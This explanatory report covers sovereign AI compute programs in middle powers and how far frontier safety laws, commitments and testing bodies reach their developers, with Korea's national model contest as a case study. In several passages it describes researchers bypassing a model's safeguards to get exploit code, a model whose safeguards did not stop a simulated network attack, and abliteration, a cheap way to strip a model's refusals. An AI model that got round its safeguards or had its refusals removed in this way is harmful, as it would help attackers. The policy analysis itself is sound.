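# Sovereign compute programs in middle powers and frontier AI safety regimes

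## What sovereign compute programs and frontier safety regimes are

A sovereign compute program is a government effort to fund, subsidise or secure AI processors under national control for domestic users. Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, France and Japan each have one in some form. A frontier safety regime is the set of company promises, laws, testing bodies and export controls through which governments and developers try to keep the most capable AI models from causing serious harm. Sovereign compute programs enable more organisations to train large models, and the regime may or may not cover those organisations.

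### Models, processors and compute

A general-purpose AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. To train one, a developer feeds it text, images and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. A big training run occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request than training, but the total becomes large when millions of people use it.

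Both jobs run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. "Compute" means this processing power and the hardware that supplies it. The unit for measuring the computation in a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A single processor performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

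A country that trains no models can still do inference at home by running someone else's model on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that states starting with little AI capability can achieve this kind of control but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. That starting point fits some of the six countries better than others.

Running somebody else's model is easiest when its developer has published the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer that keeps its weights private serves the model from computers it controls and can cut off any user. Open-weight models also weaken the case for national training projects. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Chinese models close to the frontier cost so little to obtain that spending heavily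 to reproduce another general-purpose model is hard to justify commercially.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability existing at the time, so which models qualify changes as capabilities advance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes frontier status from generality, which is the range of tasks a model can do. Many general-purpose models are far from the frontier. Some legislators have used an amount of training compute to define frontier models because it is easier to measure than relative capability. It is an imperfect substitute because a fixed amount doesn't adjust as the frontier advances, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

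### Why governments pay for compute

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. The paper lists national security and economic competitiveness among countries' reasons for investing in it. French President Emmanuel Macron called AI a question of sovereignty around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage".

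Language is one practical motive. Much of the domestic effort goes into cheaper multilingual models for markets the large American companies serve badly, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo written with the Carnegie Endowment after a workshop in June 2026. Another motive is industry, since Japan and Korea have factories, robots and the operating data these produce. Brookings thinks these offer the two countries a better opportunity than building another chatbot. The third motive is security. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that defending the computer networks of hospitals, power grids and ministries will increasingly require access to the best models. They concede that this risk is mostly in the future, since ordinary security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

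None of these motives has much to do with the dangers of the models. According to the Stanford memo, large cross-border risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats or AI agents acting outside human control, have not been central to sovereignty debates, because many governments regard them as remote or less pressing than dependence. This impression comes from a single workshop and may reflect its timing, five days after the United States cut off foreign access to two leading models. If it is right, there is little reason to expect governments to add safety conditions to their compute programs unprompted.

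Funding also limits what a program can buy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier systems, and that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. By comparison, the European Union opened a tender in July for up to seven very large AI data centres, funded by at most 10 billion euros of EU and national money.

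### The June 2026 directive

Losing access to foreign models was a largely hypothetical risk until June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework in which the federal government could examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. A week later the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

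On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports need a licence. Anthropic immediately needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running, as it explained that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

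The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it repeated the exercise with weaker models already on the market, and they found the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it made a specific claim and named the models.

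The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two powers the department relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated use over the internet as an export. It had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it authority to control remote access. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on country-specific rules. An Anthropic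 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, and approved the model's use by a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it had been taken offline, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Mythos 5 returned first to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners at home and abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted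 partners. Anthropic has since begun selling successors to the June models.

Allied governments arrived at that month's G7 summit unsettled, and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described the episode as a boost for Europe's sovereignty agenda. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks the fear is overblown. He believes the administration reacted hastily to an alleged security hole with the only tool it had, and that a White House trying to coerce allies would choose something less damaging to its own companies. He may well be right about intent, but a ministry planning for the next ten years has to account for Washington's power to cut off access. Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official sought a guarantee of access in Washington and did not get one.

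Governments that buy their own processors are still exposed to American decisions. Most of the chips that sovereign programs want are American designs, and the department that wrote the June letter also licenses their export. Brookings notes that the cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs planned for Japan's Noetra project would remain subject to American jurisdiction. Building at home puts a government in a better position than relying on a service that its supplier can switch off overnight, because installed chips keep working, but the government still depends on future deliveries of hardware.

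### The parts of a frontier safety regime

Companies make voluntary commitments. A developer may publish a safety framework, meaning its own rules on which capabilities would trigger which safeguards or a halt, or it may promise a government early access to its models. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would let designated US government partners test models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, before broad release. It also promised to tell those partners promptly about significant ways round the safeguards. Such promises can be detailed and useful, but they apply only to the companies that make them, and a company can generally revise them.

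Frontier AI safety laws mainly use compute thresholds to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of models above these thresholds take on duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Legislators target the model rather than each product because, as Schwab and colleagues explain, training fixes a model's dangerous capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them. Compute is also useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until somebody tests it.

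Government bodies do some of that testing. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In July 2026 they jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used a simulated company network with 32 steps between entry and full control. The best American models typically reached step 28 or 29, while Kimi K3 typically reached only step 17, though it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two bodies published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the full weights, and had no authority to delay the release. Almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which do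 not include the United States, also lacks the power to act on what it finds.

Export controls were a tool of trade and security policy long before they were applied to AI, and those of the United States matter most here. They govern who may buy advanced chips and, briefly in June 2026, also governed who could use two models. A January 2025 rule, described in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on chips, which it presented as a way to stop foreign companies from evading the restrictions by renting processors in third countries (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim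 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores licence requirements for three groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed states. These requirements depend on where the chips go and who uses them, regardless of how dangerous the resulting model might be.

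### Middle powers and the gap in question

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, but the term has narrower meanings in writing about AI. Chatham House applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. Schwab and colleagues more strictly define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has influence as a market or rule-maker but has no frontier developer. A jurisdiction meets the second condition if, by published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations as of 30 July 2026. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere build general-purpose models below that threshold. Their sample includes all six countries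 with programs listed above except Saudi Arabia.

Under that definition, Korea or the United Arab Emirates would stop being a middle power if its sovereign compute program produced a frontier model. Its position as a regulator would also change. Schwab and colleagues single out middle powers because each must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it can neither license nor tax. A state with a frontier developer at home could regulate models while their capabilities were being developed, but it would also be regulating a company that it had equipped and perhaps partly owned. Under a looser definition, a middle power is any state other than the United States and China with the money, market or expertise to influence how others build and use AI, so Korea would remain one however good its models became.

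The two questions are whether public compute leads domestic developers to build frontier models, and whether existing commitments, laws and testing bodies cover those developers whether or not they do.

A developer can be outside the regime for three reasons. First, it may not have signed the voluntary commitments, which bind only those who sign. A company that grew by using public processors may never have faced the pressure that led the large American laboratories to sign. Second, its model may fall below a compute threshold, either because the model is small or because the developer adapted someone else's open-weight model and used little compute of its own. In both cases, the number of operations can understate what the finished model can do. Third, there may be no body with the power to test the model. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the jurisdictions they studied, only the EU places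 a binding duty on model developers to undergo evaluation.

These gaps are independent. A company may have signed every pledge and still train below both thresholds, and a company that trains above both may be in a country whose safety institute can only request access. Each gap also needs a different fix. A company can close the first by signing, while legislators can close the second by changing what the law covers and the third by giving the institute legal power to demand access. A government that provides processors can also make testing, reporting or access a condition of receiving them.

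## How much public compute it takes to train a frontier model

Working out whether a public allocation of processors could train a frontier model starts with a multiplication:

training FLOP = processors × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

"Processors" is the number used for this run, usually far fewer than the developer has in total. "Seconds" is how long the run lasts; six months is about 15.8 million seconds. The other two terms are easier to get wrong.

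### Peak rates and utilisation

A chip's peak rate is higher for numbers stored in fewer bits, which are less precise. Developers have mostly trained in 16-bit formats, and some now do much of the work in 8-bit ones. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" rates, which assume the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve a zero. Developers can rarely use this shortcut in training, so the figure to use is the "dense" rate, which is half as high.

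Nvidia lists a sparse 16-bit rate of 36×10^15 operations per second for a server with eight Blackwell-generation B200 processors. Halving that to get the dense rate and dividing by eight gives 2.25×10^15 for one B200. Nvidia's preliminary dense rates for Rubin, the next generation, are 4×10^15 in 16-bit, 17.5×10^15 in 8-bit and 35×10^15 in 4-bit arithmetic. The highest rate listed for Rubin, 50×10^15, does not apply to training estimates because it is a sparse rate for running finished models.

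Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Chips sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other chips, and one failed part can halt a run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. Large runs commonly reach 30 to 50 percent, though the range is wide. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting existing models for sovereign use, applies the formula to check its models against the EU's 10^25 threshold. Its developers measured 85 percent utilisation in one stage and 56 percent in another, so their total was 2.2 times higher than if they had assumed 30 percent throughout.

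Training compute can also be estimated without information about the hardware. Developers feed text to a model in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. According to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), each parameter takes about two operations per token to produce a prediction and about four more to work out the correction, so training FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count. The larger of the two Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) has 32 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. The smaller model has 8.6 billion and uses all of them on every token, so it took more compute to train. Training it on 10.5 trillion tokens took about 5.4×10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold.

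Using both methods on one model shows how far off an estimate can be. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean model, on processors it had procured itself. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens for the model, which gives 2×10^24 FLOP. It also lists the hardware as 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, running for about 73 days in an 8-bit format. An H200 peaks at about 2×10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second, so the cluster would have done 1.3 to 1.9×10^25 operations at full speed. SK Telecom therefore got only 10 to 16 percent of the peak. An official who knew only the hardware and assumed 40 percent of peak would have overestimated the training compute by a factor of 2.5 to 4.

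### Three allocations

Suppose a government gives one team 1,000 B200s for six months, and the team achieves 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

1,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58×10^7 ≈ 1.4×10^25 FLOP

The team would pass the EU's threshold after about 129 days. The Californian and Korean thresholds are both 10^26 operations. The team would finish with a seventh of that and would need three and a half years to reach it.

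Ten thousand newer processors, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would reach 10^26 operations in 116 days. That rate is conservative for Rubin, at a quarter of the chip's 16-bit peak. At 40 percent of that peak, ten thousand Rubin chips would take 72 days. In 8-bit arithmetic they would take 17 days at 40 percent utilisation, though SK Telecom's experience suggests that 40 percent is optimistic in that format. At 15 percent they would take 44 days.

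The Japanese case is larger still. According to Nvidia (2026), Noetra, a company set up by 44 Japanese firms to build models for robots and factories, is to have 27,500 Rubin processors with support from the economy ministry. If Noetra used all of them to train one model, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, it would reach 10^26 operations in 26 days.

| Allocation | Number format | Sustained rate per processor (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Total after six months (FLOP) |
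|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s | 16-bit | 0.9×10^15 | 3.5 years | 1.4×10^25 |
| 10,000 newer processors | any | 1×10^15 | 116 days | 1.6×10^26 |
| 10,000 Rubins | 16-bit | 1.6×10^15 | 72 days | 2.5×10^26 |
| 10,000 Rubins | 8-bit | 7×10^15 | 17 days | 1.1×10^27 |
| 27,500 Rubins (Noetra) | 16-bit | 1.6×10^15 | 26 days | 6.9×10^26 |
| 27,500 Rubins (Noetra) | 8-bit | 7×10^15 | 6 days | 3.0×10^27 |

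The Rubin rows assume 40 percent utilisation, so the 8-bit figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### The gap to the leading labs

The leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so the comparison rests on outside estimates. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of training runs, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses about 3×10^26 FLOP for the frontier runs of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one model, "probably Mythos 5", at 1.3×10^27 FLOP. This last figure is an informed guess, and it is more than four times the one in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

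These estimates are still accurate enough to distinguish the three allocations. In six months, a thousand B200s would deliver about a thirty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, too little to train a frontier model with the leading developers' methods. Ten thousand Rubins would deliver half of Grok 4's compute in 16-bit arithmetic and perhaps more in 8-bit. Several of the six governments could afford a cluster of that size, and one team with exclusive use of it might complete a single training run on the scale of the 2026 frontier.

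It would have to do so soon, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Noetra's processors are to go to a site in Sakai, near Osaka, that should be complete in 2028, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The LessWrong post's forecast for training a frontier model that year is 2×10^28 FLOP. Noetra's most favourable six-month total is about a seventh of that, and its 16-bit total is about a thirtieth.

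The final training run also uses only a small part of a frontier developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds this pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai as well as at OpenAI. The rest of the research budget goes mostly to experiments to find out which methods work. A team with only enough compute for one frontier run would therefore have to rely on methods developed by others and succeed on its first attempt.

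The total fleets show the difference better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100s, an older Nvidia chip that does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, 615,000. OpenAI's fleet had quadrupled in each of the two preceding years. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Measured by 16-bit speed, Noetra's whole cluster equals about 110,000 H100s, and the 1,000 B200s equal about 2,250.

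After the June directive, Anton Leicht estimated the cost of the whole undertaking in *The Moonshot*. He assumes that a coalition of middle powers would need roughly what one major American lab has already scheduled: about 3 million Blackwell-class chips over four years, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts and costing $275 to $300 billion. He says he is no specialist in data centres and may be far off. A third of his estimate would still be about $100 billion, which is comparable to the sums in the Gulf. Woodward and Rogoyski report more than $100 billion of planned investment in Saudi Arabia, and about $148 billion that the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Noetra's planned 140 megawatts is about a fortieth of Leicht's power figure.

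China offers the best evidence on whether a developer can manage with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November report summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a tenfold disadvantage is probably too much to overcome. A lab with less compute can invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute to test their own. It can also copy the leaders' discoveries, but they can copy its discoveries too, and they will have moved on by the time a copied method has gone through a three-month training run. Training on a stronger model's outputs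 does favour the lab with less compute, and Epoch AI tentatively thinks this shrinks the gap several-fold without closing it.

Three months later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* notes that only days earlier the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs too "compute poor" for the frontier. Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, another LessWrong post, gives a less favorable assessment. It reports a preliminary score that puts K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and describes its practical performance as about what one would expect from a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both assessments are compatible with Epoch AI's argument, since a lab with a fraction of the leaders' compute has stayed close behind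 them without overtaking them. That may be good enough for a middle power, and models at that level may be capable enough to matter for a safety regime.

### What the investment totals include

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the most complete list of what governments are buying. It covers government-backed projects in compute, models and data outside the United States and China. At its launch in April, it listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's authors. By the August update, it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Of the new projects in the first half of 2026, 80 percent were for infrastructure.

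Investment is much more concentrated than projects are. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. India has the most projects, eleven, but that count is a poor indicator of how many processors any one Indian developer can use.

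These totals can't be used in the formula without adjustment. CNAS cautions that they combine plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the source documents often don't distinguish between them. Japan's current position includes up to 1 trillion yen of state support for Noetra, whose site won't be ready for about two years. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN has a target of 2,200 megawatts, which Woodward and Rogoyski list as planned investment.

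Budgets and power supplies are also poor guides to the number of processors. The index lists a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which has a little over 4,000 Blackwell processors. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-processor cluster at $3 to $5 billion, so most of the Abu Dhabi budget presumably pays for something else. Nvidia advertises a design that fits 40,000 Rubin processors into 100 megawatts, while Noetra plans 27,500 for 140 megawatts. If an announcement gives only the power supply, the number of processors is therefore uncertain by a factor of two.

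Most public compute is meant to be shared. France's Adastra2 machine, with 112 AMD processors, is open to academic and industrial researchers through a national allocation system. If a government divided 10,000 Rubin chips equally among ten teams, they may produce many useful models but no frontier model, because each team would need about two years to reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. One team using the whole cluster would need 72 days.

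Many of the processors will never train a large model because they will be used to run finished ones. The Abu Dhabi cloud is meant for both training and running models, and its intended customers are government departments and regulated industries. Even OpenAI, whose business depends on having the best model, used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users.

The developer using a data centre may be foreign. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A data centre in the Gulf or in France can train an American lab's model, in which case the host country would have a frontier-scale cluster without having its own frontier developer.

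According to CNAS, about 40 percent of sovereign model projects now train from scratch, a new high. All the resulting models lag far behind the frontier, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Even with all its parameters active, a 70-billion-parameter model would need some 24 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's training-compute threshold, more than twice what SK Telecom used for A.X K1.

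### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

Even an accurate count of training compute can mislead governments and developers about what a model can do, partly because training methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25×10^25 in two years, which is within reach of the 1,000 B200s and only just above the EU threshold. Moonshot claims that two changes to K3's architecture made its training about 2.5 times more efficient than its predecessor's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3*. OpenAI, a leading developer, also used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than the model before it, according to the newsletter Transformer. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns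 from a general body of text.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Training on another model's outputs, or distillation, weakens the link further. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. The 1,000 B200s could supply three times that in six months. DeepSeek then trained much smaller "student" models on R1's answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a 32-billion-parameter student 62.1 percent and a 7-billion-parameter one 49.1 percent. This kind of training needs only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter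 model takes under 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU line. Epoch AI warns that such students tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that smaller students lose more of the teacher's ability. Even so, distillation improves a small model while adding very little to its own training compute.

Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, takes even less compute than training a new one. In *Thomson*, adapting the larger model took 4.6×10^23 FLOP in total, or about 88,000 processor-hours on B200s, which the 1,000-processor team could complete in under four days. The same project tried abliteration, a technique for suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests. One trial on a small model took fifteen minutes on eight processors and used 4.9×10^18 FLOP, about a two-millionth of the EU threshold. A developer with a modest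 public allocation and an imported open-weight model can therefore change which requests the model refuses with very little compute. Noetra may make this option more widely available, since it plans to share its pretrained weights broadly with Japanese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining raises a similar problem. In this stage the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek used it to turn an ordinary language model into R1, and the compute cost about $294,000, according to a peer-reviewed account cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At an assumed two dollars per processor-hour, that would pay for about six days on 1,000 processors. Leicht objects that such figures mislead, because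 training after the first stage has become much more expensive since 2025. He is right that R1 is a poor basis for a frontier lab's budget, but a state-backed team that wants one particular skill from an existing model doesn't need a budget that large.

General capability is an imperfect guide to danger. At release, K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents. But when the British and American government testers gave it 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for about twenty of them.

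## Korea: processors awarded by competition

Korea's government lends processors to a handful of developers, compares their models about every six months and stops lending to the weakest. This contest, the national AI foundation model project, began in June 2025. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on.) It aimed to produce a Korean language model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). By the autumn of 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the contest, had decided that the project was too small to reach the frontier and was planning a second one, with ten times as many processors behind a single effort.

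### The first round and the borrowed encoders

The ministry chose five consortia, led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to keep four after the first round, three after the second and two after the third. The two finalists would then each have 1,000 processors throughout 2027.

In January 2026 the Korean government disqualified Naver Cloud, the cloud and AI arm of the portal operator Naver, from its national AI foundation model competition for breaking the originality rule. It also dropped NC AI. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the rule requires each team to train its model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and training process. Teams may use open-source tools, but no outside licence may restrict what Korea does with the result.

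Naver Cloud's model handled video and sound as well as text, so it needed encoders, which turn images or sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken its encoders from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged, as its technical report stated. In the briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said developers commonly use outside encoders and he objected only to the unchanged weights. Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model, but the evaluation had already closed. It accepted the decision and did not reapply. Critics had also complained about how Upstage and SK Telecom credited earlier work, but the experts treated that as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams continue.

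The originality rule was written for reasons of sovereignty, but it also affects how well a compute threshold works. Teams in this contest can't start from an imported open-weight model, so their training compute is a better measure of what went into their models. It is less clear whether the rule bars distillation. Ryu said teams should not free-ride on someone else's training experience, which might rule it out, but the case he decided was about borrowed weights.

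With only three teams left, the ministry held an extra call for the ten consortia that had missed out the first time and any new ones. Motif Technologies, a start-up, won the place. Ryu had promised the newcomer the same processors and the same total time as the others, with the dates shifted by about a month if necessary.

### How the points work

In both rounds, teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' experience. The ministry published averages and, for the second round, the gap between the best and worst teams, but not each team's marks.

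| Component | Maximum | First-round average (five teams) | Second-round average (four teams) | Second-round gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 30.4 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 79.7 | 68.9 | not published |

(The first-round benchmark average and the second-round total are calculated from the other figures.)

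The ministry had changed the tests, so the fall in the benchmark average doesn't mean that the models got worse. The first round gave 10 points for tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, 20 for thirteen widely used international tests, and 10 for tests tied to a target model that each company had chosen for itself. Ryu said that some companies, including LG, had matched or beaten their targets. LG AI Research came first in all three components and scored 90.2 overall.

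For the second round, the ministry replaced most of this with a harder measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score of model performance compiled by an independent testing company. The index was worth 25 points and the NIA tests 15, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, a report of the August briefing. No team got more than 30 of the 40 points.

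As in January, part of the user score came from a panel of 49 professionals who work with AI. The ministry added a public panel, worth 10 of the 25 points. About 1,400 people applied, and the ministry drew 200 at random. Of these, 185 took part after the ministry checked for conflicts of interest and some people did not reply. Ryu said the public's marks did not change who went through.

### How much of the score measures safety

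The only explicit safety measure is in the NIA tests, which in the first round covered mathematics, reasoning, understanding of long texts, reliability and safety. If those five subjects counted equally, safety was worth 2 points out of 100 in January, and 3 in August if the subjects stayed the same. Ryu's August breakdown does not divide the NIA total by subject, so safety's actual weight that month could have been higher or lower than 3, but no more than 15.

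Some of the experts' 35 points may also have rewarded safety. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry praised LG AI Research's model for reliability and risk management. The ministry praised SK Telecom for mathematics, Korean and large-scale commercial use, and Upstage for its link with the portal Daum and its work with a Korean chip designer. A team could evidently score well with the experts without safety being its main strength.

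The points are also added together, so a team can make up for a poor safety result with better mathematics results or a more popular service. Originality was a minimum requirement, and Naver Cloud was eliminated for breaking one rule, regardless of its score. Ryu described no such minimum for safety at either the January or the August briefing.

Officials did not name Korea's AI Safety Institute, the government's own testing body, among the evaluators. They named the NIA, Artificial Analysis, a panel of outside specialists and the two groups of users. The institute could still test the models outside the contest, but its results would not affect who gets the processors.

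The teams have to disclose technical reports and training logs, the records produced during a run. In the first round, ten specialists from industry, universities and research institutes read these to check each team's development methods and originality. Naver's own report disclosed the frozen encoders. An expert could normally also use training logs to work out how much compute a run had used. The Korean government therefore already has a way to inspect state-backed training runs, though officials have described it only as a check on authorship and technical quality and have mentioned no duty to report incidents or dangerous capabilities.

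Ryu said in January that the government wanted participants to release their results as open source so that the whole Korean industry could build on them. Neither briefing set out a required licence, a deadline or a safety test that models must pass before their weights are released. Leaving out a safety test matters most for a program that encourages open release, because published weights cannot be recalled.

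### The August results

On 18 August the ministry kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and eliminated Motif. Epoch AI had listed all four teams' models as notable: LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom's A.X K2, Upstage's Solar Open2 and Motif 3. The listing is a form of international recognition, but it doesn't mean a model is at the frontier.

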